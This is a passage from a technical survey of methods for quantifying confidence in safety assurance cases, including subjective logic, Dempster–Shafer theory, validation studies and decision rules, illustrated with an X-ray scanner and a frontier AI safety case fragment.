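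- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The company updates its safety case within five more days.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims has a probability based on its evidence and another for a side claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. The step from the subclaims to the conclusion also has a side claim, which makes seven components. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product of their probabilities is 0.17. The doubts (one minus each probability) add up to more than one, so the lower limit on the probability that all seven components hold is zero.

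The researchers then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven components have the same probability *p*, the product method requires *p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9927. Adding the doubts requires 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is 0.9929. Either way, each component needs about 99.3%. These seven components are only a fragment of a safety case. With a hundred components, each would need 99.95%.

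Writing the components as opinions wouldn't lower this requirement, because multiplying opinions gives the same projected probability as multiplying their projected probabilities directly. With a base rate of 0.5 and a prior weight of 2, a component needs 135 successes and no failures to reach a projected probability of 99.3% that the next trial will succeed. That many trials is feasible for an automated monitor, but few companies would rehearse an emergency shutdown 135 times.

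The calculation is too strict in treating every subclaim as necessary. The paper notes that if the company updates the safety case early, it has more time to take the system offline, so it could still meet the seven-day limit even if detection took two days. The probability of meeting the limit is therefore somewhat higher than the product. The deduction rule can account for this because it includes an opinion about the conclusion if the premise is false, and here that opinion shouldn't be (0, 1, 0).

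### Checking the logic before the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both had been part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building assurance cases, and the frontier AI study took them from there. Bloomfield and Rushby found that both calculations gave very low figures for the main claim and took almost no account of how the argument worked.

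In their replacement, reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve them, or accept the few that pose negligible risk. They then check that each claim follows from the claims below it. They give plain probabilities to the evidence and assumptions only after these steps, and carry them upwards with a formula that depends on why the argument has several subclaims. The table uses three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

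| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the later two given the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
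| They overlap completely | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Independent checks of the same thing | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on how the step is classified, so classifying it correctly matters far more than small errors in the inputs. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) starts from Dempster–Shafer theory and reaches the same result as the last formula for two fully relevant pieces of evidence. For example, confidences of 0.5 and 0.75 combine to 0.875.

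Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate independent checks with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that normal operation never runs but that a fault might trigger. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, an automated inspection of the code, gives 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence in the side claim that the two methods are sufficiently independent, to get 89.5%.

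They take this to show that diversity adds little when the side claim is weak, but the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second check that finds nothing wrong shouldn't reduce confidence. If the two methods turn out not to be independent, the tests still give at least 95% confidence. Weighting the two cases gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. This calculation uses the law of total probability, on which deduction is based, and it works better here than their rule.

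The weighted average can also be too high, depending on the claim. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%, which is reasonable for the claim that the system will cope with whichever situation arises next but too high for the claim that it can cope with all three. The second claim can't be more probable than its weakest part, at 80%, and if the doubts were independent its probability would be 68%. Ayoub's average has the same problem, so an assessor should check whether the claim is about the next occasion or about every occasion.

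For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network, a graph of which probabilities depend on which. A mistake in a specification, for example, can cause a fault in the software and also in the test oracle, which decides whether the software's output is correct. With probabilities they admit are invented, an incorrect system would pass its tests 33% of the time. Insisting on a specification that is easy to test reduces this to 13%. They value the exercise for revealing that the oracle was the weak point. Somebody has to draw the network by hand, because an assurance case doesn't show these dependencies.

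In the frontier AI fragment, the three subclaims build on one another, so the new method also multiplies them. It gives 0.218 before the last side claim and 0.17 after it, as the old method did. Each component must therefore still reach 99.3%.

### The objection that triples answer three questions at once

Bloomfield and Rushby think that Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic suit weighing evidence but not reasoning from that evidence to the main claim. They argue that such methods are used to make three assessments at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives counter-arguments, and how strong it is. Disbelief in a subclaim may mean that the subclaim doesn't follow from its evidence, that a critic has found a fault, or that a few tests failed. Once one triple combines these reasons and several rules have processed it, nobody can separate them.

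This is also their answer to the masking examples. They concede that most methods, including their own, aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But under their procedure, nobody would have accepted the subclaim with the invalid proof as true, and reviewers would have corrected the case before calculating anything. Reviewers would also have stopped for the operating records that contradicted a claim, because those records would have been a defeater. They agree that small doubts multiply under the product formula, which is one reason they dropped it as the main method. They still suggest calculating it as a warning, because it reacts strongly to weak subclaims.

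Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about dividing hazards is less convincing. In a variant they discuss, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower. That may not hold if ten engineers each study one part thoroughly. Their own formula contains a better answer, which is that each of the ten parts carries a tenth of the original weight, so the average stays at 72.5%.

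A defender of triples can accept the procedure and still use triples. Subjective logic doesn't require an assessor to calculate a result while a defeater is open, and stopping at any subclaim with substantial disbelief would have caught both masking cases. A single probability doesn't allow such a rule, because it doesn't show disbelief separate from uncertainty. In the traffic-sign paper, Herd and colleagues see Assurance 2.0 as compatible with their approach and use the triple to show explicitly how sound each piece of evidence is.

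The check for soundness is also less clear-cut than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Reviewers have to decide whether each subclaim is true, but for most claims about AI systems they can only judge how probable the claim is. When Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the frontier AI fragment, they used a confidence of 48% for the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. It is hard to see how a claim more likely false than true could have passed the soundness check. In practice, reviewers need a threshold for "true enough", and a triple would help them see why a claim falls short of it.

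The defence is limited, because little disbelief should remain if reviewers really have resolved every defeater. Guiochet and colleagues go further and set disbelief to zero from the start, reasoning that a finished safety case contains no refuted elements. Belief and uncertainty then add up to one, so the triple carries no more information than a single number. Triples are therefore most useful while people are still building and challenging the argument, when some subclaims could turn out to be false.

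## Checking whether the resulting numbers can be trusted

An assessor can apply every formula correctly and still get a figure that has little to do with how safe the system is. Anyone who recommends a method for calculating confidence should therefore have evidence that its results are accurate. Graydon and Holloway looked for such evidence in their NASA study, the source of the failed scanner test and the 21 hazards, and found very little.

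### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory, Jøsang's triangle or a related method called evidential reasoning, and one uses a weighted average. Most of the papers supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible result.

Graydon and Holloway tried to recalculate each example, then changed it to see whether the technique would produce an implausible result. They kept the original rules and weights where possible, so that a defender couldn't dismiss the new result as a misuse of the technique. A single implausible result is enough to show that people can't rely on a technique in every case, while a plausible one is only weak support for it.

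Nine of the twelve techniques have known counterexamples. Of the papers proposing the other three, two had no example that could be recalculated, and the third made claims that were too unclear to vary. Six techniques let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence, and three gave different answers when the analyst regrouped the hazards.

Using ordinary probability didn't prevent such failures. Three of the five Bayesian-network techniques had counterexamples:

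- In one, an airspeed probe that the system depended on turned out to fail too often, but confidence in the safety claim fell only from "high" to "medium".
- In another, confidence that the developers had identified every hazard dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%, while confidence that the system was safe dropped only from 90% to 86%.
- The third assesses the frequency and the severity of failures separately. It couldn't distinguish a system whose worst failures were among the rarest from one whose worst failures were the most common, although the second carried about a million times as much risk.

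Five of the six techniques related to triples also had counterexamples. The study doesn't show whether triples or probabilities are better, because the techniques without counterexamples in both groups were the ones that had no suitable example to alter.

Some of the counterexamples result from badly chosen questions rather than faulty mathematics. One question in Sunil Nair and colleagues' evidential reasoning technique is whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards. The correct answer is yes even if the records show that they are incompetent, so the list can still get a very high rating for trustworthiness. A better question would solve this without changing any formula. Graydon and Holloway themselves say they haven't shown that the underlying theories are wrong.

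They concluded that nobody had shown any of the twelve techniques to be a sound basis for deciding whether to release a critical system. A technique might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but finding out would require controlled experiments or historical records. The study dates from 2016, so it doesn't cover Assurance 2.0 or the methods of Herd and colleagues.

### One experiment and one survey

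The fifteen papers contained only two empirical assessments. In the first, Cyra and Górski gave simple arguments to 31 master's students who had attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. The students worked in three groups of about ten, and each group handled a different kind of argument step. They received ratings for the premises or supporting arguments and rated the conclusion on the method's verbal scales.

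When students judged the same conclusion twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the scale. The method's results differed from the students' answers by about the same amount, 0.66 to 1.10 steps.

This is encouraging, but the match is less close than it looks, because both answers in a repeated judgement contain some error. If those errors are independent and equally large, a method that predicted each student's own average perfectly would still differ from a single answer by the repeat difference divided by √2, or 0.44 to 0.73 steps.

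Cyra and Górski used the same student answers to assign a number to each phrase on the scale and to measure the method's accuracy. Numbers fitted this way will match some accidental features of those answers, so the method may be less accurate for new people. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which in a group of ten would mean fitting the scale to nine students, predicting the tenth student's answers, and repeating this with each student left out in turn. Graydon and Holloway found no mention of cross-validation.

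Even a perfect match would only have shown that the method reproduces these students' judgments. Nobody knew the correct confidence for the arguments, and the students may have been wrong.

The second evaluation was Nair and colleagues' survey of 21 safety experts, some of whom the researchers had picked themselves. The experts watched a presentation about the technique and then said whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. People often give the answer they think researchers want, and these experts had no data on accuracy to go by, so the survey shows only that 13 of them found the idea promising.

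### A test on 1,000 court cases

Court cases have known outcomes, which makes them easier to test on than assurance cases. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) compared ways of combining evidence by using them to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases.

Each case contains about 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts. A simple statistical model scored each paragraph by its words, and several rules were then tested for combining the scores. Saka measured the chance that a case with a violation would score higher than a case without one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaging the paragraph scores achieved 0.834, Bayesian updating 0.817 and Dempster's rule only 0.541. Dempster's rule led to a confident answer in only a few cases, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

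In a second test, two language models scored the paragraphs of 200 cases, half of which involved violations. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was about 0.16 both for the model's own prediction and for a plain average of its scores. The gap rose to 0.46 when Saka combined the scores by Bayesian updating and Dempster's rule. GPT-5.5's combined scores had the same large gap.

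Saka attributes the problem to a mismatched base rate. The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, and the Bayesian formula treats that figure as neutral, so a paragraph with a score of 0.7 counts as evidence against a violation. In one case where the Court did find a violation, Claude gave all nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, but the formula produced a probability of 0.12. With a base rate of 0.5, it would have produced more than 0.999999. Neither probability is sensible, because nine paragraphs about one dispute aren't nine independent pieces of evidence. Correcting the base rate would therefore solve only part of the problem.

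These results are a strong reason not to multiply many related pieces of evidence. They are weaker evidence about triples, because Saka didn't test subjective logic. Cumulative fusion adds up observations, so if all the paragraphs were equally uncertain, it would rank the cases much as the plain average does. The resulting uncertainty would still be too low, because cumulative fusion also assumes the pieces of evidence are independent.

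Saka argues that fusion is useful for deciding which cases to send to a human. Without Dempster's rule, the fused system sent about 87% of its would-be errors for review, compared with 68% for the language models alone. But it decided only about 21% of cases itself, while the models alone decided 51% to 59%. From Saka's figures, about 21% of the fused system's own decisions were wrong, compared with about 13% for the models alone, so it was poor at choosing which cases to send. A tuned version did better, getting 96.8% of its decisions right, but it decided only 14% of cases, and always predicting a violation would have been right about 90% of the time.

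### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. All 19 relied on reviews by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 looked for defeaters and 9 used checklists. At most two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

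Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a clearly positive one. Eleven of the thirteen critics knew about such methods but had never used them on a real system. Some critics doubted that the methods worked, while others thought that a few numbers couldn't capture a detailed argument or that experts couldn't choose the inputs reliably. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics.

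Thirteen participants said that extra work prevents people from assessing confidence by any method, 12 mentioned the lack of guidance and 10 mentioned the difficulty of interpreting results. Diemert and colleagues note that one recent method based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of an argument and three for each claim above. A real assurance case with 500 elements could therefore need 1,500 numbers or more.

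Looking for defeaters seemed more worthwhile. One participant recalled that a company's first attempt found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages may not apply to the whole field. The interviews explain why people avoid quantitative methods, but not whether those methods are accurate. Nobody measured the accuracy of reviews either, and one participant thought people rely on them too much.

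### Phrases instead of triples

In a 2026 dissertation, Diemert turned the practitioners' complaints into requirements for a new method. Non-experts should be able to interpret the result, users should be able to explain how the method produced it, and the method should take as little effort as practicable. In the resulting language, Certus, an assessor can write "very high belief" instead of choosing an exact number.

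Each phrase stands for a fuzzy set, which something can belong to partly. A person's height, for example, might belong partly to "average" and partly to "tall". A phrase therefore covers a range of values without sharp boundaries, so an assessor who chooses "very high belief" doesn't have to justify choosing 0.82 over 0.87.

The values come from possibility theory, which gives a claim two numbers. Its possibility is the degree to which the evidence doesn't contradict it, and its necessity is the degree to which the evidence supports it. Necessity equals one minus the possibility that the claim is false. With no evidence, possibility is 1 and necessity is 0, just as plausibility is 1 and belief is 0 in a vacuous opinion.

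Possibility theory takes the highest or lowest value where subjective logic multiplies. If twenty claims each have a necessity of 0.95, so does the claim that all of them are true. Users can follow this easily, and small doubts don't grow as the argument gets longer. But doubts about separate hazards should add up unless they have a common cause.

Possibility theory can also show a contradiction, which in a triple appears only as similar amounts of belief and disbelief. Suppose the proof about the scanner's software limits the possibility of a fault to 0.05, and the failed test limits the possibility of correct software to 0.05. Both possibilities are then very low, although one of the two claims must be true. Inconsistency is one minus the higher possibility, which here is 0.95 and clearly distinguishes this case from the evidence about a fair coin.

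These are good reasons to prefer phrases over possibility and necessity when the users are busy engineers and the evidence may conflict. But someone still has to assign numbers to each phrase, and two assessors may mean different things by "very high". Diemert tested how Certus responds to changed inputs and how it handles large arguments, and applied it in a case study. Such tests show how a method behaves, but not whether the systems it rates highly have fewer accidents.

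### Repeating the assessment and rewriting the argument

An assessor can check a result even before researchers have validated the method. The simplest check is to give the same argument and evidence to a second assessor and compare the two triples, not just the projected probabilities. This is because two assessors can both reach a projected probability of 0.7 when only one of them thinks more evidence is needed.

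The assessors should write down their answers before they discuss them. In Diemert's study, two analysts independently labelled the topics in each interview and agreed on 58% of the detailed labels. They agreed on 97% after discussion, but only the 58% measures how similarly they had read the interviews.

If two assessors get very different results, the number depends heavily on who produced it. Agreement doesn't show that the number is right, since both assessors could, for example, have trusted the same faulty report. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always gives "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

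They also suggest checking whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar results. An assessor can ask a second author to write an argument from the same evidence. If the results differ enough to change the decision, the assessor needs to reconsider the value given to each step. The results may differ only because one author divided a step into several. Similar results don't prove that the arguments are complete, because both authors may have overlooked the same hazard.

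### Inserting a refuted subclaim

Another check is to change the triple for each subclaim in turn to (0, 1, 0), leaving the others at their original values, and recalculate the main claim. If the main claim needs all of its subclaims, belief in it should fall to zero each time. If refuting a subclaim barely changes the result, either the main claim doesn't need it or the assessor has chosen the wrong formula. The assessor should also try (0, 0, 1), which should increase uncertainty without adding disbelief.

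This check takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet and would reveal when averaging has obscured a refuted hazard. It can't show whether the formula handles ordinary doubts well. Multiplication, for example, passes the check but exaggerates doubts that have a common cause.

### Varying the base rate and the prior weight

The assessor should also recalculate the result with other defensible values of the base rate, *a*, and the prior weight, *W*. Changing *W* means recalculating the triple from the test counts, because the triple depends on *W*. The table shows the projected probability that the next test will succeed after a run of tests without failure.

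| Successful tests | *a* = 0.2, *W* = 2 | *a* = 0.8, *W* = 2 | *a* = 0.2, *W* = 10 | *a* = 0.8, *W* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 800 | 0.998 | 0.9995 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

After eight tests, the result depends mostly on the assumptions, so reporting a single figure would be misleading. After 800, changing the assumptions hardly affects the estimated chance of success, but the estimated chance of failure still ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.01. The assessor should therefore vary the assumptions and check how much the quantity that matters to the decision changes.

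Hafver and colleagues warn against this kind of analysis for their own three-valued method. They show how to convert the method into a probability calculation, which would show which doubts affect the result most, but they think the numbers would look more precise than the evidence justifies. That is a good reason to round the results and report a range, but not to skip the check. A narrow range shows only that the assumptions about *a* and *W* have little effect on the results. If all 800 tests used the wrong specification, every figure in the table would be equally misleading.

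### Comparing forecasts with incidents

The only direct test of accuracy is for the assessor to record each forecast in advance and then check how often the claims turn out to be true. About 90% of the claims with a projected probability of 0.9 should be true. The test requires many claims, because zero to four false claims would be unsurprising among twenty independent claims with that probability.

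Accidents are usually too rare for such a comparison. Suppose the claim in an assurance case is that a system has at most one accident per million hours, and the system then runs for 100,000 hours without one. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, there would be a 37% chance of no accidents in that time. Companies also tend to keep their safety arguments confidential, which makes it hard for researchers to collect enough cases.

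Smaller events are more useful than rare disasters for checking an assessor's forecasts. An assessor can forecast how many cones a detector will miss next month, whether an audit will confirm that staff followed a procedure, or whether a reviewer will overturn a subclaim within a year. Good results on these forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of rare disasters, which may have different causes. The record can also mislead if engineers repair systems because they got low scores, since those systems may then perform well even if the scores were accurate.

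The same record can show whether the assessor's *u* reflects how much evidence is missing. If it does, projected probabilities with a high *u* should change more, on average, than those with a low *u* when similar amounts of new evidence arrive. If both change equally, the triple is no more useful than its projected probability.

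## Making and reporting a decision

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence and found that few explain how to use the result when deciding whether to put a system into service. Without a decision rule, a reader can't tell whether 80% confidence, for example, is too little, just enough or far more than necessary.

Newer methods also don't specify how much confidence is enough. Herd and colleagues tell assessors to revise an argument until they reach "satisfactory confidence", but don't define it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the choice of a threshold to future work and notes that even 95% could be far too low for a high-risk system.

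### Three rules for one triple

The main claim in Herd and colleagues' partial-confidence scenario has the triple (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). Their argument is abstract, so suppose the claim is that the X-ray scanner will never give a passenger too much radiation. This requires that the software is safe and that at least one of two shut-off devices works.

The chance that the claim is false ranges from 0.05, the disbelief, if all the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour, to 0.26 if it all counts against it. A base rate of 0.5 splits the uncertainty evenly and gives a chance of 0.155.

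Suppose the regulator accepts at most a 0.10 chance that the scanner is unsafe. It might base this limit on a comparison of the consequences. If approving an unsafe scanner would do nine times as much harm as approving a safe one would do good, approval does more good than harm on average only when the chance is below 0.10. The regulator should set the limit before seeing the triple, so that it isn't tempted to choose a limit that the scanner meets.

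The simplest rule compares the projected probability that the claim is false with the limit. That probability is 0.155, which exceeds the limit, so the regulator refuses. Any base rate above about 0.76 would reverse this decision.

A worst-case rule counts all the uncertainty as danger, which is the same as using a base rate of 0. The chance of danger is then 0.26, and the regulator refuses again. This rule prevents anyone from passing an untested system by choosing a generous base rate, but it leaves out the risk of refusing. Suppose the airport would otherwise keep an old scanner with the triple (0.80, 0.20, 0). The old scanner looks better under this rule, at 0.20 against 0.26, although the new one is probably safer if 0.5 is a reasonable base rate.

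The regulator can also set separate limits, such as 0.05 for disbelief and 0.05 for uncertainty, which together guarantee a belief of at least 0.90. The scanner just meets the disbelief limit but far exceeds the uncertainty limit, so the regulator should ask for more evidence. The separate limits must not add up to more than the overall limit. If both were 0.10, a scanner with the triple (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) would pass, although the chance that its claim is false is at least 0.10 and could be 0.20.

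Separate limits are also useful for subclaims. The subclaim about the second shut-off device has a disbelief of 0.30, which adds little to the disbelief in the main claim because the first device may work. A limit on disbelief for each subclaim would catch it. Herd and Heinemann suggest a similar limit for systems in use, with a safety manager stepping in once disbelief exceeds it.

### The same probability with a different problem

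A second scanner has the triple (0.84, 0.15, 0.01). With a base rate of 0.5, its projected probability is 0.845, the same as the first scanner's.

| Rule | First scanner | Second scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Projected probability | 0.155, refuse | 0.155, refuse |
| Worst case | 0.26, refuse | 0.16, refuse |
| Separate limits | Too much uncertainty, gather evidence | Too much disbelief, change the system |

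The limit of 0.10 lies inside the first scanner's range of 0.05 to 0.26, so new evidence could put the scanner above or below it. The second scanner's whole range, 0.15 to 0.16, is above the limit.

Test counts make the difference clearer. Suppose each triple came from tests, with a prior weight of 2, and the claim was that the next test would succeed. The first triple is equivalent to about seven successes and half a failure. Six more successes would bring the chance of failure below 0.10, and the probability of getting six in a row is about 45%. The second triple is equivalent to 168 successes and 30 failures. Reaching the same limit would take 110 more successes in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The engineers should find out what caused the 30 failures and fix it.

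### Choosing what to investigate

An assessor can make the instruction to "gather evidence" specific by changing one part of the argument at a time and recalculating. The table shows the results for the first scanner, with Herd and colleagues' values for the parts left unchanged.

| Change | Main claim | Chance that it is false (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) | 0.155 |
| Evidence for the second shut-off device confirmed | (0.80, 0.00, 0.20) | 0.10 |
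| Evidence for the second shut-off device refuted | (0.64, 0.15, 0.21) | 0.25 |
| All evidence beyond doubt | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | 0.07 |
| All reasoning steps beyond doubt | (0.87, 0.04, 0.09) | 0.09 |

Checking the second device is a good first step, because either result would help the regulator. A good result would bring the scanner to the edge of the limit, and a bad one would raise disbelief above 0.10 and show that the design needs work. Evidence alone could never satisfy the worst-case rule, because doubt about the reasoning would remain. The assessors would also have to justify the steps of the argument better.

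*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a formula for ranking doubts. Its researchers would first deal with any doubt about the logic of the argument. For each remaining doubt, they add the probability that it is justified to the confidence the main claim would gain if somebody dismissed it, and divide the sum by the effort of investigating. They try this on two doubts about an AI company's defences against new cyberattacks, with invented numbers:

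- Attacks might go undetected for weeks: (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38.
- Managers under pressure might not shut the system down: (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85.

The company would therefore look into detection first. One weakness of the formula is that the gains in confidence, 0.08 and 0.03, are so small beside the probabilities that they barely affect the ranking, so the researchers recommend testing different weights. The formula also mixes two aims, finding real flaws early and raising confidence. A team that only wanted to raise confidence would multiply each gain by the chance that the doubt is unjustified, which gives 0.033 and 0.013 per unit of effort. The order stays the same here but might change with other numbers.

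### Does every decision come down to one probability?

A defender of single probabilities can object that each of the three rules leads to a choice that some single probability would also have produced. A regulator who approves the scanner acts as if the claim had less than a 0.10 chance of being false, and one who refuses acts as if the chance were higher. On this view, the worst-case rule amounts to using a base rate of 0 without stating it, and the regulator might as well state a probability and defend it, as Elga's argument about bets would require.

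This is right when the regulator must decide now, but usually the regulator can wait, and the projected probability doesn't show whether waiting is worthwhile. An investigation that settled the claim for certain would be worth the same for both scanners, since both have a probability of 0.845. But real investigations rarely do that, and for the second scanner another round of the same tests would hardly change the figure. A full probability distribution would also show this.

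A regulator may also have reasons to adopt the worst-case rule without believing that the worst case is true. If uncertainty counts against developers, they have a reason to run tests that they might otherwise avoid for fear of the results. But the regulator will sometimes reject good systems whose developers couldn't afford to gather the evidence.

### Questions for experts and pictures for executives

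Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but to add the questions about evidence for and against a claim. Lohn offers two wordings for the first question and prefers "how strong is the evidence" to "how certain are you". This makes sense because many people would answer a question about certainty with another probability.

Lohn expects great ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks these may lead to stronger policies. That could be good if the risk is serious and research could clarify it. But plausibility is a poor guide by itself, because any catastrophe that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 1. A government that ranked risks by plausibility alone would put the least studied ones at the top, however far-fetched.

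Executives who must approve or stop an AI system may have little technical background. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving them a diagram with separate ratings for evidence quality, argument quality, scientific agreement and numerical confidence, plus a short written explanation. A high rating for agreement would mean that outsiders with different incentives, such as regulators, had reviewed the case thoroughly. The paper's sample diagram shows low numerical confidence, and the researchers expect an executive to ask why. They also recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials and keeping the designers out of the feedback rounds.

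The same paper advises saying that harm has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because the second wording can encourage people to take risks. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, suggest giving both figures, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. Giving both seems better for a safety assessor, who should inform the decision without steering it.

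Herd and Heinemann expect the people who operate a system to follow its triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty as it changes, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries with a record of how the operators handled each violation. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could avoid constant false alarms by reacting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. Waiting would delay the quick response that their update rule was meant to provide, so it suits minor violations better than dangerous ones.

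### Likelihood and confidence in climate and intelligence reports

Other fields have long reported uncertainty in two parts. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote guidance on this for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. IPCC authors can describe a probability with a fixed term, such as "likely" for 66% to 100% or "very likely" for 90% to 100%. They can also rate their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, and is not meant to be read as a probability.

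The guidance forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, so the phrase could describe a fair coin landing heads but not a claim that nobody has investigated. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report that and give no probability. They also rate evidence and agreement separately, whereas a triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty doesn't separate the two.

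The disadvantage is that authors should normally have high confidence before they give a likelihood. An official who must act on a poorly understood risk therefore gets no number, even though a triple would help most in that situation.

US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It defines seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts may also give a level of confidence, which reflects factors such as the quantity and quality of their sources, but they must not put it in the same sentence as a probability. They should also name developments that would change their judgement.

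The scanner's projected probability of 0.845 is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on ODNI's. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people may interpret such terms differently when the possible consequences are more serious. Herd and colleagues want standard phrases for triples because engineers and managers find phrases easier to discuss, but an assessor who uses them should print the numbers next to them.

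### Whether readers keep the two apart

The intelligence agencies' experience with confidence levels is discouraging. NIU (2024), a paper from the National Intelligence University based on information up to April 2019, describes years of confusion, in which agencies used different definitions and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials were puzzled by sentences that contained both a probability and a confidence level. This led to the rule about separate sentences, but the confusion continued after 2015. Earlier, in 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in its sources, then dropped the scheme.

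As an example of nonsense, the paper describes analysts who have low confidence in their judgement that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. Under the formula for projected probability, a probability of 0.97 with a base rate of 0.5 leaves room for an uncertainty of at most 0.06. The base rate for an invasion on any given day is far below 0.5, which leaves even less room. But it would be sensible to say that Sylvania will almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow and that there is hardly any intelligence about its plans. Countries rarely invade each other, so the high probability comes from the base rate. Readers can see this only if the report states the base rate, and neither the IPCC's scale nor ODNI's has a place for it.

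Experiments give more reason for hope. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could change the estimate. In one experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people without experience of such assessments could consistently tell the parts apart when they made political forecasts.

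Readers therefore seem able to handle more than a probability if somebody explains exactly what the other figures mean, which the agencies often failed to do. The experiments were about politics and security, so they don't show that a manager would read a triple correctly. They do suggest a weakness in reporting only *u*, because a large *u* could reflect unreliable sources or tests that nobody has run. A manager deciding whether to wait mainly needs to know how far new information could change the result, so the report should explain that in words.

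### A model statement

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that every evaluation end with a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators describe their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. They also want evaluators to record any doubts that they have knowingly accepted. A short summary for the first scanner could go at the top of such a statement:

> The assessors do not yet recommend approving the scanner. For the claim that it will never give a passenger too much radiation, their belief is 0.74, their disbelief is 0.05 and their uncertainty is 0.21. The chance that the claim is false is about 16%, which is above the limit of 10%. The 16% figure uses a base rate of 0.5, a default chosen because there are no records of comparable scanners. With other base rates, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 26%. Successful tests of the second shut-off device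 would raise confidence most, lowering the chance that the claim is false to about 10%. A mistake in the verification of the software would reduce confidence most, because there is no other evidence that the software is safe.

For the second scanner, the assessors would recommend changing the design and would describe the known failures in the last paragraph. If two sources contradict each other, the assessors should say so in a separate sentence of the summary.
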